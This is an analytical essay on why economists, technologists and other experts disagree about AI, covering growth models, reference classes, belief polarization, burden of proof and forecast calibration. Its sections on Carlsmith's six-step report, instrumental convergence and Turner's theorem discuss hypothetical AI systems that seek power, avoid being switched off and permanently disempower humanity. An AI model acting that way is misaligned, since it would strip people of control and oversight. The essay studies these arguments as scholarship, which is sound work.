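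Yudkowsky took the inside view and thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed everyone else. In every earlier acceleration, people had made better tools and institutions, but the human brain that invented them had stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the intelligence that does the inventing, and each improvement would make the next one easier. He also argued that the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's is small compared with the difference in what the two species can do, so a modest change in design might produce a huge change in power.

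Hanson distrusted this argument because it relied on abstract ideas that nobody had tested against many past cases. People can easily invent a plausible mechanism for a future event without noticing what it leaves out. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as with textbook projects. If AI changes the process, the old cases may be a poor guide.

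A more general objection to the outside view is that every case belongs to many classes. AI is a software product, a general-purpose technology and a form of automation. It might also be the start of a new growth era, or the arrival of a more capable species. Predictions that AI will end or save the world also belong to a long class of such forecasts, all of which have been wrong so far. A narrow class contains more similar cases but fewer of them (Hanson's class of new growth eras contains only two transitions), while a broad class contains many cases that may be irrelevant to AI. Counting cases doesn't show which similarities matter, so choosing a class requires some theory of how AI works, which is the inside view again. People who skip this step can trade favourite comparisons indefinitely, which participants in these debates call "reference class tennis".

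The outside view is still useful because it makes people say what they are comparing AI with. It is most reliable when many plausible reference classes give similar answers, but for growth after AGI they give very different ones.

### Economists and technologists

Cunningham collected forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth and divided the forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect less than three percentage points, while the insiders expect much more, as much as 30 in some cases.

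The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He combined an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks with another that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut labor costs on each of these tasks by 27 percent and, after allowing for other costs, got a productivity gain of at most 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median estimate of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much.

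The economists' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their forecasts aren't independent. According to Cunningham, studies from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both use Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, uses his figure of 23 percent. The Bank for International Settlements took its 1.5 points a year from earlier estimates, including one by Goldman Sachs. If the framework leaves out something important, such as entirely new products or AI that speeds up research, several of the forecasts have the same gap.

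The chart may also exaggerate how far apart the two professions are. When Karger and colleagues put the same questions to both, the median answer in every group, including employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5 percent a year. People who publish economic forecasts may have stronger views than their colleagues. Some of the high numbers are also conditional. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated their figure of 18 percent for a scenario in which machines can do all work within 20 years. People in the same job also disagree. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers from one team have timelines for major milestones that differ by factors of two or three.

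In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they call economic growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent. Evidence that AI is getting better would do little to settle this disagreement, because both sides already believe that it is.

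### How assumptions decide the answer

Economists don't find explosive growth absurd in principle. Clancy acknowledges in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that some mainstream growth models imply it once AI can do all the mental work a person can. The question is what has to be true for those models to apply.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. Their main assumption is that tasks are "weak links", so the scarcest ones limit everything else. A restaurant with infinitely fast ovens still needs someone to carry the plates. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of cooking can replace the waiters. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up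 a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

*(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))*

Suppose AI did this to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the American economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. It would rise by half if σ were 0.5, more than triple if σ were 0.75, and be infinite if σ were 1. So two people could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still make very different forecasts because they disagree about σ, which has nothing to do with AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why the two camps disagree.

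The full model adds time and feedback. Machines get better at their tasks faster than people do, so growth comes mostly from handing more tasks to machines. The tasks of research are on the list as well, so automation produces new ideas and the ideas produce more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers:

- **American private business.** Machines' productivity at a task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth in income speeds up so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075.
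- **The computer industry.** The difference is 9.5 points. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it also means that nothing in the model still limits growth.

Jones and Tonetti use Φ for the strength of the feedback. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes when Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ) when Φ is below 1, where *n* is the population growth rate. The computer version has Φ = 2.06. The business version has Φ = 0.95, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19 percent if the population grows at 1 percent a year, though the economy would take a very long time to reach it. So even the numbers that look like business as usual for the next fifty years eventually lead to growth that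 no country has ever sustained.

The evidence does little to show which possibility is right. Using the numbers for private business, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second, but the paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". The historical numbers are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how fast automation had spread since 1950, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

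Recent data count against the most literal reading of the computer version, which has growth at 4.2 percent in 2020 and above 6 percent by 2030. American GDP grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). But someone who expects AI to take off later can move the starting date. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model whose fastest case has growth of 13 percent by 2040. It calls much of Jones's reasoning sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes.

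### Whether starting beliefs explain the dispute

Clancy returned to the subject in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, August 2026), where he argues that neither side has persuaded the other because both sides' arguments are weak. A model that gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so nobody should change their mind much after reading it. What people believe about AI and growth therefore depends mostly on their priors, which come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI.

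The history of one model supports him. Epoch AI, a research group, built GATE to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI, whose debate had shown "no sign of convergence" (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). With its default settings, GATE predicts growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. But its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model might be wrong. Since Erdil himself gives GATE limited weight, a skeptical reader has little reason to give it more.

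AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a different explanation. It traces the spread in forecasts, from 0.1 to 30 percent, to three specific assumptions and claims that each leads to predictions people can already test. If so, the dispute is more about facts nobody has yet established than about general outlook. Both explanations can be partly right. Researchers can measure how many firms use AI and how much money it saves them, which would help to settle a dispute between Acemoglu and Aghion. But the long-run forecasts depend mainly on whether AI will be able to do the last few percent of tasks, which researchers can't yet measure.

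Different priors also don't fully explain how superforecasters and AI experts responded to each other's arguments in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100 fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the experts' median stayed at 25 percent. If both groups had given the arguments the same weight and differed only in their priors, the experts' median would have fallen to about 14 percent. The two groups probably also disagreed about how good the arguments were, though medians are only a rough guide to how individuals changed their forecasts.

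Different priors and weak arguments are enough to explain why people disagree and keep disagreeing, but not why so many of them are sure. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker joked that economists would call a forecast of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI people would call it insanely low. If the arguments are weak, neither reaction is justified unless the prior was already extreme, and an extreme prior would itself need justification.

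A reference class can justify an extreme prior only for someone who is very sure it is the right class. Suppose one class implies a 0.1 percent chance of explosive growth and another implies 25 percent. Someone who can't decide between them should average the two and say about 13 percent. To get down to 1 percent, they would have to be about 96 percent sure of the first class. The same arithmetic applies to people who are nearly certain that growth will explode. Philosophers have no accepted rule for choosing a class, so it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

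Some writers on each side accept that their view is uncertain. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) is skeptical of an imminent transformation, partly because "crazy things rarely happen". But he knows of no conclusive argument against it, so he thinks skeptics have to allow that they may be wrong and that governments should take the possibility into account. On the other side, an analysis described in Discover Magazine's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* found that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it is "currently unwarranted".

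Agreeing on a prior would help, but the economist Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks it is nearly impossible to find a prior for future technology that everyone accepts. He also argues that GDP is a poor guide to how well off people would be in different technological futures. If he is right, some of the people arguing about growth rates may disagree less than they think about how AI will change people's lives.

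### When the same evidence pushes people apart

In the example of the skeptic and the concerned person, both credences rose. But sometimes the same evidence makes one person more confident in a claim and another less, and psychologists have often called this irrational. In an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it wasn't.

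*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions while both follow Bayes' rule. This can happen when what the evidence implies about a claim depends on some other question, on which they have different priors. If they agree on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, they have the same likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction.

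For nuclear power, the third thing might be what a safe plant is like. On one view, breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant catches them. On the other, a safe plant hardly ever has breakdowns. Jern and colleagues suggest this explanation without giving numbers, but the numbers they use for a similar study of religious belief fit it well. Suppose the supporter and the opponent agree on all of the following:

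- if nuclear power is unsafe, the chance of reading about a contained breakdown is 40 percent;
- if it is safe because plants catch their faults, the chance is 60 percent;
- if it is safe because plants hardly ever have faults, the chance is 1 percent.

The supporter starts out 82 percent sure that nuclear power is safe, and almost certain that if it is safe, this is because plants catch their faults. The supporter therefore puts the chance of reading such a report at about 59 percent if nuclear power is safe. This is higher than the 40 percent chance if it is unsafe, so the report is evidence of safety and raises the supporter's credence to 87 percent. The opponent starts out 18 percent sure that nuclear power is safe, and thinks that if it is safe, the two explanations are equally likely. The opponent therefore puts the chance of reading the report if nuclear power is safe at only about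 30 percent. This is lower than 40 percent, so the report is evidence of danger and lowers the opponent's credence in safety to 14 percent.

The same effect could occur in the argument about AI and growth. AI improved quickly up to 2025 while American growth stayed ordinary. An economist who believes in weak links may take this as confirming that better AI doesn't do much for growth. A technologist who thinks growth will take off only when AI can do almost everything may have expected ordinary growth at this stage, and may see the rapid improvement as a sign that the takeoff is getting closer.

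Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiments they discuss, including Plous's, can't rule out that people reasoned like this. When they filled in the probabilities in their models at random, the two people's beliefs moved apart in 5 to 12 percent of trials, so the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, but it isn't the usual result. To find out whether this reasoning explains a real dispute, someone would have to ask both sides about their background assumptions before showing them the evidence.

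Bayes' rule also can't justify a change of mind that a person could have predicted. As Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a standard Bayesian's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If an economist taking a job at an AI company expects that after a year there she will, on average, put the probability of explosive growth at 50 percent, she should already put it at 50 percent. Yet people can often predict which way their friends and colleagues will shift their views. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that such predictable changes can still be rational, but his argument requires giving up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions.

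## What different professions accept as evidence

Two people with the same prior can still draw different conclusions from the same report, because they may give it different likelihood ratios, partly as a result of their training. Mathematicians learn to trust a proof and to distrust a pattern, however long it has held. People who forecast computer prices learn that extending a past trend often gives a better prediction than a clever explanation of why the trend must soon change. Chemists want to see a reaction happen in the laboratory, and historians ask whether anything similar has happened before.

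Each profession's standard of evidence makes sense in its own field, where people can usually get the evidence they ask for. But chemists can't test a technology that nobody has built, and a proof about it has to assume something about how it will work. A trend that points toward it may stop before it is built, and every precedent comes from some other technology. Specialists can therefore see what is wrong with each other's best evidence without noticing how little their own kind of evidence can show.

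### The dispute over molecular assemblers

The engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued about nanotechnology from 2001 to 2003. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had proposed molecular assemblers, machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by holding reactive molecules in position until they bonded. Assemblers could also copy themselves, which would make almost anything cheap to manufacture, but copies that escaped might multiply out of control. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) supported the idea with hundreds of pages of calculations about error rates and tiny parts such as bearings and gears, but nobody had built an assembler.

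Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, made two objections to assemblers in Scientific American in September 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold several neighbouring atoms as well as the one it was placing. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for them all. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

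Drexler answered in open letters, and Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between the two men in December 2003. Drexler said his machines neither had nor needed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules inside living cells, work without them, so an argument that ruled out all precise molecular construction would also rule out life. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a silicon chip. (Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in liquids containing almost no water.) Drexler said his factories would use mechanical arms and conveyors, with no liquid. Smalley thought this ignored most of chemistry, since pushing two molecules together doesn't usually produce the reaction you want.

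Drexler used an engineer's standard. He took a design that obeys known physics and leaves generous margins for error as good evidence that someone could eventually build it. This standard has worked before. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach orbit, and one first did in 1957. Smalley used a chemist's standard. Because plausible reactions often fail in practice, he gave little weight to one that nobody had carried out. Drexler wanted to know which physical law his design broke, and Smalley wanted to know the actual chemistry, but neither got an answer.

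Later evidence didn't fully support either man. In 2003 physicists at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a very cold surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. This showed that sticky fingers aren't always a problem, though moving one atom is much simpler than running a factory. Both men had been confident in their views, but in 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. It recommended funding experiments that would connect the calculations to laboratory results.

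### Who has to prove what

Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about who had to prove his case. Smalley treated assemblers as impossible until someone showed how to make one, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about them. Drexler thought people should prepare for such a dangerous technology unless someone could show that it wouldn't work. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side is expected to.

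In most countries, a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas a software company can sell a new program until someone shows that it does harm. AI developers come from the software industry and are used to its rule. People who fear an existential catastrophe want AI to follow the rule for medicines, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

The two rules can give opposite answers even when everyone agrees on the probability. Suppose that releasing an AI system would bring a benefit worth 1 if all goes well and a loss of 50 if it causes a disaster. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, the system will probably be fine, so nobody has shown that it is dangerous in the ordinary sense, but it hasn't been shown to be safe enough to release either.

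The word "conservative" means different things in different professions. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge. A conservative estimate of its income assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative estimate of the load it must carry assumes ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts modest progress in AI is being conservative in the accountant's sense, while the conservative assumption in the engineer's sense is that AI will become very powerful.

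The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who predict catastrophe must support such a strong claim with an equally strong argument, especially now that governments are acting on it. This demand is reasonable if the claim is that catastrophe is likely. It is less reasonable if the claim is only that the chance is above 2 percent, because an argument can fall well short of proof and still justify that. To show that precautions are unnecessary, a skeptic would have to argue that the probability is very low, not just point out gaps in the other side's case.

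### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to quantify a long argument about AI is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith published their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

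| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
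| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's answer is the product of his six numbers:

*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

The result depends heavily on small differences in the probability of each step. Carlsmith's six numbers have a geometric mean of about 0.61. If every step had a probability of 0.9, the product would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, so raising all six from "somewhat likely" to "very likely" makes the catastrophe about ten times as probable. When he tried low and high values for each step, he got answers from about 1 to 40 percent. He said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Nate Soares, a much more pessimistic researcher, agreed in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential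 risk?”* that the risk was at least 5 percent, but thought 5 percent was much too low.

One objection to splitting a claim into steps is that it lowers the final estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to argue that you can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

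Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky on what he considered the main error, failing to change your mind about later stages after assuming that the earlier ones happened. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 30 percent chance in a safe one. Each step considered by itself has a 60 percent chance, and 0.6⁶ is less than 5 percent. But the true chance of all six is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, about 27 percent, because if the first few steps happen, the world is probably dangerous and the remaining steps are likely too.

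Carlsmith assumed the earlier steps had happened when he estimated the later ones, but he acknowledged that people find this hard to do fully. People may also avoid probabilities close to 1, and someone who never gives a step more than 80 percent can't get more than 26 percent for all six. A catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps, and Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two to allow for this.

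Defenders of multiplying reply that it is correct if the numbers are correct, and that weak steps in a long argument are easy to miss when nobody lists them. Someone who gives a six-step argument a 50 percent chance without listing the steps is still committed to an average of about 89 percent per step, and may not believe each step is that likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the opposite method has its own bias. If you list ten independent ways for something to happen and give each only a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 65 percent.

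Listing the steps separately is useful because it shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters were about twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the first three steps, which cover whether people will build dangerous AI, but about fifty times as optimistic on the last three, which cover what happens next. The largest difference is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would go on to disempower everyone. Someone who saw only the overall estimates might have guessed that superforecasters doubt that powerful AI will arrive. Part of the remaining difference is about values, since Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a question of ethics.

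The method is also inexact. Multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps gives 0.2 percent, but their median estimate for all six happening was 1 percent. This doesn't prove that splitting the question lowered the answer, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. A separate question, about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, got 6 percent, but it covers a longer period and more ways for things to go wrong, so it isn't a fair test of the bias either.

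### What a theorem can show

Carlsmith's middle steps draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as more resources and not being switched off, and would therefore tend to seek them. Thorstad thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that finds power useful might likewise seek very little of it, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

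Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize part of the idea mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, an AI can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign each state a different value and shuffle the values among the states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest value in only a tenth of the shuffles. In the rest, the AI does better by staying on. The real theorem covers much more complicated cases, but it also relies on counting how many arrangements of an AI's values would favor keeping its options open.

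Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it implies about real AI, because developers don't shuffle values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI can only count sheep. By the same counting argument, most AI systems would then choose to count sheep forever. Either the danger is easy to remove, or counting arrangements of values is weak evidence of how an AI will behave.

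These are strong objections to treating the theorem as a forecast, but Thorstad's evidence that training will produce decent values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It replied that it wouldn't infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognize the right answer, which is useful because some older examples assumed an AI too crude to understand its instructions. But a system's answers in a conversation are poor evidence of what it would do if it had laboratories and money, and an engineer would want to test its behavior.

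### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Many AI researchers have never studied these arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published papers or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about a tenth responded. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn connections, and found most of his safety researchers through a fellowship he attended. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

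Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people held views from both clusters. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated.

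Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives the first figure as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

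Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a silly idea has little reason to read about it. Or a person's job could explain both, since safety researchers have to learn these terms and most of them already worried about AI when they chose the work.

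As part of the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news story about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, a clear summary by Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, might have had a visible effect. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed anything except a large effect. People also learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from studying a field.

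Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain every case, since Thorstad knows them in detail and still finds them unconvincing. Safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields, so a skeptic could equally say that they worry because they don't know enough about how AI works. To find out which explanation is right, someone could randomly assign machine-learning students to a full course on AI safety and measure their views a year later.

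### Trend lines and theories of history

Some of Field's respondents understood what they had read but rejected it as the wrong sort of evidence. One complained that the text had drawn conclusions "naively from a graph" and said nobody with a scientific brain would do that, although people who study technological progress routinely draw conclusions from graphs.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly hold different views of history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

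The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis had a long argument about how technology grows. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks growth always meets a limit, so it follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The simplest S-curve grows at a rate of *r*(1 − *x*/*L*), where *r* is the starting rate, *x* is the present size and *L* is the limit. At 10 percent of the limit, it still grows at 90 percent of the starting rate. Early data therefore fit both curves almost equally well, and the choice between them depends on where someone expects the limit to be.

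Kurzweil accepts that each single technology levels off, but says a new one then takes over and keeps the overall trend going. This makes his theory hard to test, because any slowdown could be a pause before the next technology. Both methods have failed badly. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams found that coal production kept doubling, applied the same law to human thought, and predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 percent.

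Economists generally look at much shorter periods. According to Fisher and Severini, Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. Economists have also measured a trend in the opposite direction. A 2020 study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more researchers. As with economic growth, the forecast depends on which historical evidence the forecaster starts from.

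Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof. In their view, anyone who says AGI is near has to show that intelligence can exist outside biology, that we could recognise it, that long-run patterns in history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This standard seems right for people who call the transformation inevitable, but too demanding for everyone else. If AI is already close to doing most jobs, steady progress would be enough to get it there without exponential growth. An AI that can do a scientist's work would change the world whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. Some of the remaining questions are more technical than the paper suggests, since economists can measure whether AI makes research more productive.

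### Builders, users and people who choose the field

Someone's position in relation to a technology can matter as much as their training. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave an example in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built the guidance systems had some doubts because they knew about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the accuracy figures. People who used or promoted the missiles saw mainly the finished figures and were more certain. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred a rival weapon, such as the bomber, also had strong doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among users and promoters the "certainty trough".

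He offered the trough as a rough pattern, and it doesn't always hold. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that model builders sometimes trusted their models too much, and that scientists who worked more closely with weather observations could be better at spotting the faults. Builders know more about a system's weaknesses, but they have also spent years trying to make it work.

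If the trough applies to AI, executives who sell AI products should be more certain about them than the researchers who train the models, even apart from their financial interest. But a researcher may doubt that today's system will work reliably and also fear that a later one will be too capable, so being close to the technology could make someone look like both a skeptic and an alarmist. Field's survey is inconclusive. His industry respondents were a little more likely than academics to think that the risks are overstated, but a little less likely to think that we can always turn AI off. There were fewer than twenty of them, and they included both builders and users.

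People also choose their professions partly because of what they already believe. A 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers found that about 15 percent accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Studying the arguments may persuade people, but it is at least as likely that religious people find the subject more interesting. The same doubt applies to AI safety researchers, who were far less likely than Field's other respondents to think that the risks are overstated. It also applies to engineers, since people who fear AI may decide not to build it.

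Carlsmith doubted his own estimate partly because most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who had come to the subject out of worry. He thought this had probably influenced him in ways he couldn't fully correct. Surveys can have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on expert surveys for the dates in his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014). Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 percent of the people contacted for the main survey replied, and that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

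When a field attracts mostly people who already believe a claim, their agreement is weaker evidence for it, though this doesn't show that they are wrong. If only believers entered the field and nobody changed their mind afterwards, everyone in it would believe the claim whether or not it was true, so their agreement would be no evidence either way. People who changed their minds after joining are more informative, particularly if they moved away from the view that brought them in.

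## How much confidence the experts' records support

An expert's past forecasts are better evidence of good judgement than the agreement of colleagues, because who chose to enter the field can affect whether colleagues agree but not whether a forecast turns out right. Researchers who have compared many people's confidence with their results have usually found them overconfident. But "overconfidence" has more than one meaning, and an expert can be overconfident in one sense and not in another.

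### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that psychologists had often treated as one:

- overestimation, or thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz answers right when she got three;
- overplacement, or wrongly thinking you did better than other people, like a student who believes she came top when half the class beat her;
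- overprecision, or being too sure that your belief is accurate.

To measure overprecision, psychologists ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

The three errors don't rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the opposite. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, finds it very hard and gets 2. She doesn't fully trust her impression that it went badly, so she guesses 3. She knows less about her classmates' scores, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated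 her score, though not out of vanity, and placed herself below average.

An expert who is sure that her rivals are wrong is mainly at risk of overprecision, which means being too certain of her own answer, even if she thinks they are as clever as she is. Overplacement can then follow, since if her answer is certainly right, anyone who gives a different one must have judged this question worse. People usually rate themselves below average at hard things such as juggling and riding a unicycle. Long-range forecasting is also hard, but it may not humble experts in the same way, because they get no sign that a forecast for 2050 has failed for decades, whereas a unicycle rider falls off within seconds.

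Experts' forecasts sometimes reveal overprecision before anyone knows the answer. Suppose one expert is 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032, and another is 90 percent sure that it will arrive between 2040 and 2080. At most one of these ranges can contain the date. In a hundred disputes like this, at most 100 of the 200 ranges could be right, so experts who claimed 90 percent confidence would be right at most 50 percent of the time. This doesn't show which expert is overprecise in any particular dispute, and one of them may be perfectly calibrated.

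### What opposed certainty costs

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is:

*Brier score = (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose three experts forecast the same event, one saying 95 percent, one 5 percent and one 50 percent.

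| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the 95% and 5% forecasts | 0.4525 | 0.4525 |

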